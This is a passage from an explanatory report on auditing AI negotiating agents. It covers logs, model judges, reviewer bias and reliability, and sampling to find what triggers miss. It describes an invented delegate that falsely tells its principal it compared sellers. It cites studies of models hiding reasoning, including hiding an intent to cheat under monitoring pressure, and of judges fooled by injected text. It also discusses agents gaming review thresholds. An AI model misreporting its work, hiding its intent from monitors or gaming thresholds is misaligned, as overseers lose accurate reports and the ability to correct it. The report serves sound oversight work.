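- the model version, its settings and any instructions the vendor added

The times in the delegate's log matter as much as the contents. Some agents in Liu's tests made deals that met the principal's old minimum but not the new one, and a reviewer can't recognize that failure without knowing when the delegate received the new minimum. Error messages help the reviewer distinguish a delegate that never received a quote from one that ignored it.

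Accurate records can still fail to settle a dispute if nothing links them. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction, the retailer has the order and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. Luitel suggests giving each task a reference number that every company involved would store with its records. A principal can already do this within its own systems by attaching one number to a negotiation's instructions, messages, approvals and payments.

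### Proposed rules for keeping records

Two proposals from 2026 would make usable records more common, but neither is in force. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5051, covers agents that act for users on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, and the Senate referred it to the commerce committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would have to keep real-time auditable records, follow the user's instructions and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

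An earlier, more detailed U.S. Senate discussion draft, from June, would let users ask to see records of the actions an agent took for them, except records they had told it to delete. The draft applies to platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so it would not cover a company's email negotiations with a supplier. A reviewer also needs to know what information the delegate had when it acted, which a list of actions may leave out.

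The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop standards for auditable records. As Luitel points out, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved in a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can already record the limits a user approved, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence. NIST's February 2026 draft plan on agent identity starts with agents that work inside organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

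The other proposal is technical. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe four types of record, linked by a shared identifier:

| Record | What it captures | Example from a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction** | Instructions, messages, approvals and refusals | The buyer asks for a cheap, refundable ticket |
| **Action** | What the agent did in another system | The agent pays for a ticket |
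| **Delegation** | Authority passed from one party to another | The agent hands the booking to an agency's agent |
| **Authorization transition** | Changes in what the agent may do | The buyer raises the spending limit |

In their example, a traveler asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The traveler, a booking agency and an airline each used an agent. Without linked records, the traveler can't tell which agent was at fault and so whom to ask for a refund.

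Kühlewind and Birkholz want a separate service to keep the records, because an agent's own log can't prove to anyone else what it did. The May 2026 version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, acknowledges that the design can't help if a seller's system won't record what happened, or if all the parties collude. Detailed records also create a privacy risk, since they contain the user's conversations and may reveal which services the user deals with.

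The draft has no official standing, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has not adopted it. The current version was published on September 7, 2026, and expires on March 11, 2027. In May, Kühlewind asked the organization for a session on the subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), and it declined in July. The February version of a related proposal for a common file format, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele's *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (2026), expired in August. For now, a principal has to secure good records through its own systems and its contract with the vendor.

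### Judging each decision on what the delegate could know

Once the record is secure, the reviewer goes through it in order and asks, at each step, what a reasonable agent would have done with the information available then.

| Conduct | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| **Information** | Did the delegate check prices, alternatives and the principal's needs before making an offer? |
| **Offers** | Did it open at a level that left room to bargain? |
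| **Concessions** | Did it get something in return, or have a reason to give way? |
| **Disclosures** | Did it reveal the principal's limit or private facts, or say anything false? |
| **Authority** | Did it stay within its current limits and ask when it had to? |

A 10% fall in laptop prices the day after a purchase isn't evidence against the delegate. But the reviewer should consider both the information the delegate had and what it could easily have obtained, because otherwise a delegate that checked nothing could never be at fault.

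Fixed rules can settle the simplest of these questions, as they do for event triggers. A program can search the messages for the number 600, but it will miss a delegate that writes "my client can't go much above what you paid last year." A person or a language model has to judge this kind of conduct.

Model judges are quick and consistent enough to read every flagged record, but they make many mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with those of experts on 1,302 records of agents doing tasks on websites. No judge was best at every kind of task, and none had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least three in ten of the runs each judge called successful to be failures. Fixed rules often failed runs that the experts accepted. Newer models are probably better judges, and negotiations differ from web tasks, so a principal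 should measure its own judge's accuracy.

Judges also have biases. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models tend to rate their own writing above text that people consider equally good, so a principal should avoid using the delegate's own model to judge it. Some judges are also easy to fool. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) got judges to accept answers that consisted of only a colon or a stock phrase such as "Thought process:". The counterparty's messages are part of the negotiation record and could include text meant to influence a judge.

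One workable approach is to use fixed rules for whatever they can decide and have a model judge quote the message behind each suspected failure. A person then reads those messages and makes the decision. The person should also read some records in which the model found no failures, since they would otherwise miss any failure the model missed.

### When the reviewer knows that the deal went badly

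Reviewers of flagged deals know that the result was poor, because that is usually why a deal is flagged. This may be the strongest objection to outcome-triggered review, since it suggests that the process review merely repeats the result of the outcome check.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, showed how much an outcome can affect reviewers' judgments of the care that preceded it. They took 21 cases in which patients were harmed under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, keeping the care identical but changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. They asked 112 anesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate. Making the injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by 28. The difference was statistically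 significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

Some of this shift might be reasonable, because a case summary leaves things out and a severe injury could be a sign that something unrecorded went wrong. A full negotiation record leaves less to guess at, though, and the principal has already used the price to select the deal for review.

Even a small bias would distort the findings. In the earlier example with a threshold of 1.25, reviewers open 1,307 records, of which 300 contain a process failure. If knowing the price led them to find fault with 10% of the 1,007 sound deals, they would report about 100 failures that never happened. The positive predictive value would appear to be 31% instead of 23%, and the principal would overestimate how well its triggers worked.

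Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome probably won't help much. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, told people how historical episodes had ended and asked them to estimate how likely each ending had been, as if they didn't know. They still gave the real ending a higher probability than people who hadn't heard it did.

Hiding the outcome is more promising, and it is easier with a negotiation than with a death in hospital. The reviewer's copy should leave out the shortfall score, any later complaint or refund, and the reason for the flag. Software can show the messages one at a time and ask the reviewer to rate each decision before showing the next message, so the final price comes last. The reviewer then sees the outcome and can add comments, but the original ratings stay on file. The number of ratings the reviewer would now change gives the principal a direct measure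 of the bias.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Caplan and colleagues showed that outcome information changes ratings, so withholding it should remove that influence, but they didn't test whether the remaining judgments were more accurate. Hiding the score also doesn't fully hide the outcome, because an experienced buyer will still recognize a bad laptop price.

A reviewer who knows that every record in the queue was flagged can still infer that something went wrong. Mixing in unflagged deals weakens that inference, but nobody seems to have tested how much it reduces bias in this kind of review. In the example, adding one unflagged deal for every two flagged ones would require 654 more reviews and cost $13,100. Those reviews would catch about 15 failures worth $3,000 in total, so the principal would lose almost a third of its gain from reviewing. The principal needs a random sample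 anyway, so it makes more sense to put that sample into the same queue, without labels.

Diluting the queue could also lead reviewers to miss more failures, because failures would be rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, as a baggage screener might. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. In the example, mixing would lower the share of records with a failure only from 23% to 16%, so this effect would probably be small.

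A model judge is easier to test for outcome bias than a person. The principal can copy Caplan and colleagues' method by giving the model the same record in two separate sessions, with a final price of $588 in one and $530 in the other. If the rating of the earlier steps changes, the judge should not see the price.

### How many reviewers a verdict needs

Two careful reviewers often disagree about the same record. The best evidence comes from hospitals. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. The doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but considered only 6% probably or definitely preventable (KFF Health News, *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*).

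In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) analyzed the disagreement in those reviews and in 653 reviews of 191 British deaths. The reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases, was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British data. The rest of the variation came from some reviewers being stricter than others and from inconsistent judgments of particular cases.

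Averaging independent reviews cancels out some of this noise. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

| Independent reviews | Reliability if a single review has 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.80 |

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues treat a reliability of 0.8 as the level needed for a decision about an individual death, which requires 12 reviewers. Another hospital study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, found a reliability of only 0.14 for a single reviewer. It reports 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, although the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.39.

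Noise also inflates the number of serious findings. In 9% of the British reviews, the doctor called the death probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the effects of reviewer disagreement, fewer than 1% of deaths fell into those categories. A principal that counts every negotiation in which a single reviewer found a serious failure could likewise overestimate how common such failures are.

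How well reviewers agree depends on the question. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good agreement on whether treatment had harmed a patient but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) cites an average kappa of 0.65 for the Global Trigger Tool, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers can disagree even about whether harm occurred. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 doctors rated the same cases and did not unanimously consider any of them an adverse event. Their experience and training didn't explain the differences.

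Preventability is hard to judge because reviewers have to imagine what would have happened with better care. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues therefore recommend asking reviewers how good the care was instead. Many English hospitals now use structured judgement review, in which the reviewer writes a short assessment of each phase of care and scores that phase from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A reviewer of a negotiation can score each part of the delegate's conduct in the same way.

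Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers of AI negotiations agree. Agreement should be high on whether an approval was missing, but it may be no better than in hospitals on whether a concession was premature. Twelve reviews at $20 each would cost $240, more than the $200 gained by catching an average failure in the earlier example. One reviewer is enough for a small change that is easy to undo. Two should review a contested case independently, with a third if they disagree. A principal that plans to drop a vendor or claim damages may need many more.

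Discussion between reviewers is not a substitute for independent reviews. Hofer, Bernstein and colleagues (2000) state their finding in their title, *Discussion Between Reviewers Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review of Hospital Quality*. Two reviewers who discuss a case may come to agree with each other without being more likely to agree with another pair of reviewers.

Spreading reviews over more deals gives a better estimate of how well a delegate behaves overall. At a reliability of 0.25, reviewing 96 different deals once each gives an average conduct score with about half the standard error of reviewing 8 deals 12 times each. Several reviewers should share the work, with records assigned at random, so that one strict reviewer doesn't determine the result.

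The reviewers in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* were experienced doctors who had a day of training, written guidance and a structured form. They reviewed deaths only at hospitals with which they had no connection. When a death seemed at all avoidable, an expert discussed it with the reviewer to reduce false findings. Likewise, someone who had no part in choosing a delegate or writing its instructions should review its negotiation.

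### Finding the cause

A process failure can start with the delegate or its instructions, and a poor price can also come from the counterparty or chance. Reviewers often can't tell which of these was the cause from the record alone. In the hospital study of repeat reviews, reviewers identified the same cause in both rounds in 78% of cases, but only nine cases could be compared.

Language models also have difficulty finding the source of a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave them logs of tasks that teams of agents had failed. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

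Unlike a hospital, a principal can run part of the case again. The reviewer restores the record up to the step that seems decisive, changes one thing and lets the delegate continue against a simulated counterparty. Models vary from run to run, so each changed version needs perhaps 20 runs, along with 20 unchanged runs for comparison.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
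| **Delegate** | Replace its decision with a reasonable one | Prices improve |
| **Instructions** | Reword them and let the delegate decide again | The delegate usually decides correctly |
| **Counterparty** | Substitute a more typical seller | Prices improve |
| **Chance** | Nothing | Most runs end with a better price than the original |

The results depend on how well the simulation imitates the real seller. A simulated seller that concedes too easily will make almost any change look helpful. Re-running also requires the original model version and settings, which a vendor may have replaced. The reviewer may also have picked the wrong step, so it is worth trying two or three steps, since fixing any one of several mistakes might have saved the deal.

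### What the delegate's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers will look there for motives. If a delegate wrote "I'll tell them the client can go to $600" just before doing so, the disclosure was almost certainly deliberate. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the disclosure was an accident.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

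Given those figures, reasoning that doesn't mention an influence is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a seller's false deadline influenced the delegate. If an influenced delegate would mention the deadline 25% of the time and an uninfluenced one never would, reasoning that doesn't mention it lowers the probability only to 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875).

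Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to keep cheating without revealing the intention, so someone who read only its reasoning could think its behavior had improved.

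A reviewer should base the verdict on messages, tool calls and payments, and use the delegate's reasoning to decide where to look. Any explanation the delegate gives afterwards deserves even less weight, because the model may construct a plausible account from the same record. A principal that uses review findings for training should penalize the delegate's actions, not its reasoning. Otherwise, later reviewers will have less evidence.

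### One purchase from flag to verdict

The refurbished laptop from the earlier example cost $588, but the expected price from that supplier was $546. Its shortfall score of 1.5 exceeded the threshold of 1.25, so the principal opened a review. The rest of the case is invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The principal asks the delegate to buy from its usual supplier for at most $600, get a competing quote first, and ask before paying more than $570. |
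| 9:02 | The search for a competing quote fails. The delegate doesn't try again. |
| 9:04 | The delegate offers $500, and the supplier asks for $620. |
| 9:07 | The delegate raises its offer to $560. The supplier drops to $588 and calls that final. |
| 9:09 | The delegate asks for approval, describing $588 as the best price "after comparing sellers." |
| 9:15 | The principal approves, and the delegate buys the laptop. |

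The delegate passes the fixed rules on its limit and the logged approval, but the required quote is missing. Two reviewers then rate the steps independently, without seeing the score. Both consider the opening offer reasonable. One calls the jump from $500 to $560 careless and the other calls it ordinary bargaining, so the jump doesn't count as a failure. Both give the approval request the lowest rating because the delegate hadn't compared any sellers, so the principal approved the price based on false information.

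The delegate's reasoning at 9:02 includes the words "search failed, usual supplier should be fine," which shows that it had registered the error. Its reasoning at 9:09 doesn't mention the missing quote, so the false statement could have been a careless summary or something worse.

The reviewers then re-run the purchase. In 20 runs from 9:04 with nothing changed, the average price is $581, with a standard deviation of $15. In another 20 runs, the delegate has a competing quote of $540, and the average falls to $556 with the same standard deviation. The difference of $25 is more than five times its standard error of $4.70, so it is very unlikely to be luck. These averages allow a rough breakdown of the $42 overpayment:

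- $25 came from the missing quote ($581 − $556)
- $7 came from chance ($588 − $581)
- $10 remains unexplained ($556 − $546) and could reflect a tougher supplier or an inaccurate benchmark

A further test starts at 9:02. When the search fails, the delegate goes ahead without a quote in 16 of 20 runs. With an added instruction to retry failed searches and report any missing quote, it goes ahead without a quote in only 1 of 20.

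The verdict is a process failure by the delegate on two counts, the missing quote and the false statement to the principal. The instructions contributed to the first because they didn't cover a failed search. Nothing suggests misconduct by the supplier. The finding on conduct is firm because it rests on the tool log and the messages, but the $25 loss is an estimate because it depends on a simulated supplier.

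The false statement is the more serious of the two, though it may have cost nothing by itself, because it makes human approval worthless as a safeguard. The principal should add the new instruction and a trigger for approval requests that lack the required quote. It should also search past purchases for the same error. If failed searches affected 5% of 10,000 similar purchases, the total loss would be about $12,500.

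If the log from 9:02 had been missing, the reviewer should have concluded that nobody could tell whether the delegate had looked for a quote. The review form needs to include that option. Without it, reviewers will tend to treat gaps in the record as proof of innocence or guilt, depending on how good the price was.

### Turning verdicts into changes

Hospitals hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors present complications and deaths to their colleagues. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* traces the practice to the early 20th century and names the surgeon Ernest Codman as a pioneer. The format varies. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of 38 articles, found that surgical departments mostly met weekly and medical ones monthly. In *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, Churchill, Murphy and Smith (2020) still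 saw a need for a standard structure.

Early morbidity and mortality conferences tended to focus on individual mistakes and assign blame. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Pang, Rousseau-Blass and Pang, 2018) reports that they have since moved toward standardized presentations and an analysis of how errors arise, with several professions taking part. The usual reason for avoiding blame is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

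The people who chose an AI delegate and wrote its instructions have careers to protect, so blaming the software is convenient. The Toronto car dealer did this before its manager named an employee's miscommunication as the cause. A meeting about the laptop negotiation should include whoever wrote the instructions and someone who maintains the search tool, and the participants should ask why a failed search could go unreported. Decisions about contracts or discipline belong in a separate meeting.

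The evidence that these conferences improve care is weak. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* finds no definitive proof that they work, partly because it is hard to isolate their effect on patients. *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* notes that a few single-hospital studies found fewer cardiac arrests or cases of pneumonia afterwards, while others found no improvement. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences* reports a French survey of 698 participants, 91% of whom were satisfied with how their conference was run. Participants whose conferences analyzed cases thoroughly were more likely to think the conferences had made care safer, but this is their opinion, not a measured result.

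A principal can get better evidence by giving the corrected delegate the same case again. Each meeting should therefore end with a specific change, a person responsible for it and a test. In the laptop case, the delegate passes if it reports a failed search in at least 19 of 20 new runs, which should include other products and suppliers as well as the original ones. If it reports failed searches reliably only for the original laptop, the principal should keep working on the instructions.

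## Finding what the triggers miss and how delegates adapt to them

A principal that reviews only flagged deals learns how often its triggers raise false alarms, but not how many failures they miss. In the earlier example of 10,000 deals, a threshold of 2 flags 370 deals, and reviewers find process failures in 154 of them. If they open no other records, they know only about the failures in flagged deals, so the triggers' sensitivity appears to be 100%. The true figure is 31%, because the 9,630 unflagged deals contain another 346 failures.

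Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test result influences who gets the more thorough examination that would show whether the test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
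|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal** | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| **Normal** | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, 50 of the 55 with cancer had an abnormal scan, which suggests a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 assumes that the people who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among people with normal scans, so sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

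*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that positive predictive value doesn't need this correction if the test result alone decides who gets the thorough examination. But it becomes biased if busy reviewers open only the flagged deals that look worst to them.

### A random sample of unflagged deals

To apply the correction, the principal has to review a random sample of unflagged deals. Suppose it reviews 300 and finds failures in 11, or 3.7%. If the same share of all 9,630 unflagged deals contain a failure, the triggers missed about 353, and sensitivity is 154 ÷ (154 + 353), or 30%. Counting only the 11 as missed would overestimate sensitivity at 93%, because each sampled deal represents about 32 unflagged deals.

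Another sample of 300 could easily contain a few more failures or a few less. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 2.1% to 6.4%, so the number of missed failures is probably between 200 and 620. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Deals sampled | Failures found | Missed failures | Sensitivity | Cost after the value of failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 150–950 | 14–51% | $1,200 |
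| 300 | 11 | 200–620 | 20–44% | $3,800 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 250–480 | 24–38% | $12,800 |

Even the sample of 300 is large enough to show the most important result, that the triggers miss more than half of all failures. If it had contained no failures, up to 1% of the unflagged deals could still contain one, or as many as 96 missed failures.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many missed failures the sample contains. In Cronin and Vickers' cancer example, finding one cancer among the normal scans instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. In a heart study they re-examined, there were 32 missed cases and the estimate was 65%. It would have risen only to 68% with 25 missed cases, or fallen only to 62% with 40. To find about 30 missed failures at a rate of 3.6%, a principal would need to sample around 840 deals. It could spread these over several quarters,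 as long as the delegate and the triggers stay the same.

The principal can get more from 300 reviews by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. In this version, it divides the unflagged deals into three groups by shortfall score:

| Score | Unflagged deals | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1,483 | 100 | 13 | 193 |
| 0 to 1 | 3,364 | 120 | 4 | 112 |
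| Below 0 | 4,783 | 80 | 1 | 60 |
| **Total** | 9,630 | 300 | 18 | 365 |

This design finds about 18 failures instead of 11 and gives an estimate as precise as a simple random sample of about 415 deals. The improvement is modest because each failure found in the bottom group represents 60 deals, so the principal can't skip that group just because its prices look good. Grouping by score doesn't help with failures that don't affect the price, such as a missing approval, because they are equally common in all three groups. For those failures, the principal could group deals by size or supplier instead.

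A principal with several triggers should estimate the failure rate separately for each combination of triggers that fired. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this version of the correction for three screening tests. Without separate estimates, someone estimating what the price trigger misses might treat deals reviewed because of a refund as typical of the deals that the price trigger didn't flag, although they are probably more likely to contain a failure.

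### Reviewers' mistakes in the sample

Reviewer errors distort this estimate more than they distort positive predictive value, because almost all the sampled deals are sound. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that reviewers recognize 80% of failures and wrongly find fault with 5% of sound deals. Among the 300 sampled deals, they would recognize about 9 of the 11 failures and wrongly find fault with about 14 sound deals. Extrapolating from these 23 findings would give about 740 missed failures and a sensitivity of 15%, half the true value.

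If the principal knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

true failure rate = (reported rate − share of sound deals wrongly faulted) ÷ (share of failures recognized − share of sound deals wrongly faulted)

Here the reported rate is 7.7%, and (0.077 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) gives the correct 3.6%. But a small error in the assumed rate of false findings changes the estimate a lot. If reviewers actually find fault with 6% of sound deals and the principal assumes 5%, the estimate rises from 346 missed failures to 470. Having a second person recheck all 23 reported failures is safer and costs $460. That removes most of the false findings, though it can't recover failures the first reviewer overlooked.

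People should review both the flagged deals and the unflagged sample in the same way, even though having software read the unflagged sample would save money. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. In one study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard follow-up test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. Software that overlooks failures in unflagged negotiations would likewise make the triggers look better than they are.

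### Triggers that learn from past reviews

A principal may eventually train a program on past reviews to predict which deals contain failures. If those reviews cover only flagged deals, the program will have the same gaps as the old triggers.

This can happen when someone labels every unreviewed deal as sound. With a threshold of 2, the training data would then contain no failures among deals scoring between 1 and 2, although 13% of them contain one. The program would learn to ignore these deals, nobody would review them, and the next round of training data would seem to confirm that they were safe. Leaving out the unreviewed deals causes a different error. Failures occur in 42% of the 370 flagged deals but only 5% of all deals, so the program would greatly overestimate how often ordinary negotiations contain one.

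Reviewers' biases can enter the training data too. If reviewers are quicker to find fault when the price is terrible, the program will learn to treat terrible prices as a sign of bad conduct and will flag more negotiations that ended in them. Training on the ratings reviewers gave before they saw the outcome should reduce this effect.

The random sample also helps here, because the principal can weight each training deal by 1 divided by its chance of being reviewed. Flagged deals count once and each sampled deal counts 32 times, so the weighted data resemble all 10,000 deals. But the program would have only 11 examples of missed failures to learn from, so it would be wise to wait for several samples. The principal should also keep some sampled deals out of the training data to test the new trigger. Weighting can't make up for a type of deal that had no chance of being reviewed, such as purchases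 through a marketplace that the sampling left out.

### Settling just inside the threshold

So far the delegate's behavior has not depended on the triggers. In practice, somebody will update the delegate, and the number of flags is a convenient measure of whether the update worked.

Suppose a company tests two versions of its laptop-buying delegate against a threshold of 1.25. Version A's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and version B's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 10,000 purchases, A would get about 1,060 flags and B about 670, so B looks better. But prices have a standard deviation of $27.30, so B pays about $14 more per laptop on average, or $137,000 in total. By choosing the version with fewer flags, the company would select a reliably mediocre delegate without anyone having cheated. It would notice the problem if it also compared average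 scores.

People and companies deliberately stay below a threshold when crossing it brings closer scrutiny. Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms bunch just below that threshold to avoid stricter enforcement, especially in sectors where sales leave more of a paper trail. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, estimated that these firms reduced their reported revenue by €101,000 on average, or 1.7%.

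Government buyers also respond to such limits. In June 2025, US Secretary of Homeland Security Kristi Noem began requiring her personal approval for spending above $100,000. Over the next few months, her department awarded 11 contracts within a dollar of the limit, according to POGO's *$99,999 DHS Contracts Balloon Under Kristi Noem’s Directive*. It had awarded only seven others in that range since October 2015. The department said the contracts were for routine needs, and they are a tiny part of its spending, but the timing is hard to explain unless buyers were responding to the limit.

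Such bunching can itself trigger a review. IACRC's *Red Flag*, part of a guide for corruption investigators, treats several awards to one company just below a limit as a strong indicator of possible corruption. In the example, about 204 deals should score within 0.1 points below a threshold of 1.25, and about 182 within 0.1 points above it. If the counts were 300 and 90, the principal should read a sample of the 300.

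Avoiding a threshold does harm besides concealing misconduct. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found that US federal contracts bunch at an oversight threshold and that the extra scrutiny above it discourages some purchases. The contracts that received more scrutiny also turned out worse. A principal should therefore check how its reviews affect its deals, as well as how many failures they find.

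### Moving losses to where nobody looks

A delegate can also improve its score by shifting a loss into a term that the score doesn't cover. The $588 laptop scored 1.5. If the delegate had agreed to $570 plus a $25 delivery charge, the principal would have paid $595, but a score based on the listed price would have been only 0.9.

Audits in Chile had a similar effect on procedures. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compares public bodies just above and just below the cut-offs that made an audit more likely. After being audited, bodies held fewer auctions and bought more from suppliers they had picked directly, although the government was promoting auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and prices seem to have risen.

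The reason was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 checks focused on auctions but only four to seven for direct contracts. Auctions led to twice as many detected infractions. Formal punishment was rare, but 73% of the procurement officers surveyed considered the overall consequences at least as serious as losing 5% of the next year's income. An officer who wanted a clean audit was therefore better off using direct contracts, the less competitive procedure.

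Gerardino and colleagues think the same problem can occur wherever auditors try to find as many infractions as they can and people can choose their procedure. A process review could easily have this flaw. If reviewers count mistakes, a delegate that collects three quotes and misreads one will look worse than a delegate that collects none. Reviewers should therefore count a missing quote as a failure and judge how well the delegate did the whole job.

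### Surgeons and the sickest patients

A delegate could also lower its flag rate by giving up on difficult negotiations. Suppose it gets 80 easy requests, which lead to flags 2% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which do so 20% of the time. On average, 5.6% of its negotiations would be flagged. If it returned half of the hard requests as impossible, the rate among the remaining 90 would fall to 4%, but ten people would get no deal.

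The best evidence on this kind of avoidance comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

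Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that surgeons were turning away the sickest patients. Surgeons know more about a patient than any statistical adjustment can capture, so they can pick patients who will do better than the adjustment predicts. The study therefore followed all elderly Americans on Medicare who were hospitalized with a heart attack from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack.

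Compared with trends in other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4 to 5% less ill, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart attack patients did not. The number of bypass operations rose in the two states, but only among healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points and that of second heart attacks by about 0.5. The evidence on deaths was weaker. Looking only at bypass patients, Dranove and colleagues found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point, much as the favorable studies had, but they attributed the fall to the healthier mix of patients.

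Later studies don't all agree. *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality* (Chen and Meinecke, 2012) examined a period when Pennsylvania's hospitals knew that their results would count but patients couldn't yet see them, and found neither selection of patients nor better care. In a 2016 review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, 12 of 22 studies reported that public reporting reduced deaths, and only the one by Dranove and colleagues reported an increase. That tally is weaker evidence about avoidance than it seems, since a study that counts only treated patients doesn't measure what happened to those the surgeons turned away.

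The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018), which followed 111,431 people with bowel cancer in England, including those who had no operation. After the death rates of surgeons' patients became public in 2013, the share of people who had major surgery stayed at 63%, and the predicted death rate of those who had planned operations stayed at 2.7%. Their actual death rate fell from 2.8% to 2.1%. Surgeons could also have protected their figures by relabeling planned operations as urgent, because the published results excluded urgent operations, but the urgent share hardly changed.

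The English system gave surgeons little room to manipulate the data, because deaths came from national records and surgeons couldn't enter or edit the clinical data. Hospitals' results had also been public since 2010, so any avoidance might have begun before the study did. The American study covered only the first few years of reporting.

Removing the hardest cases from the published figures has had mixed results. In 2006 New York stopped counting certain heart attack patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. These patients then became 28% more likely to have a blocked artery opened, compared with 9% in other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). But *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) found that a similar exclusion in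 2010, for some patients whose hearts had stopped, changed neither treatment nor deaths.

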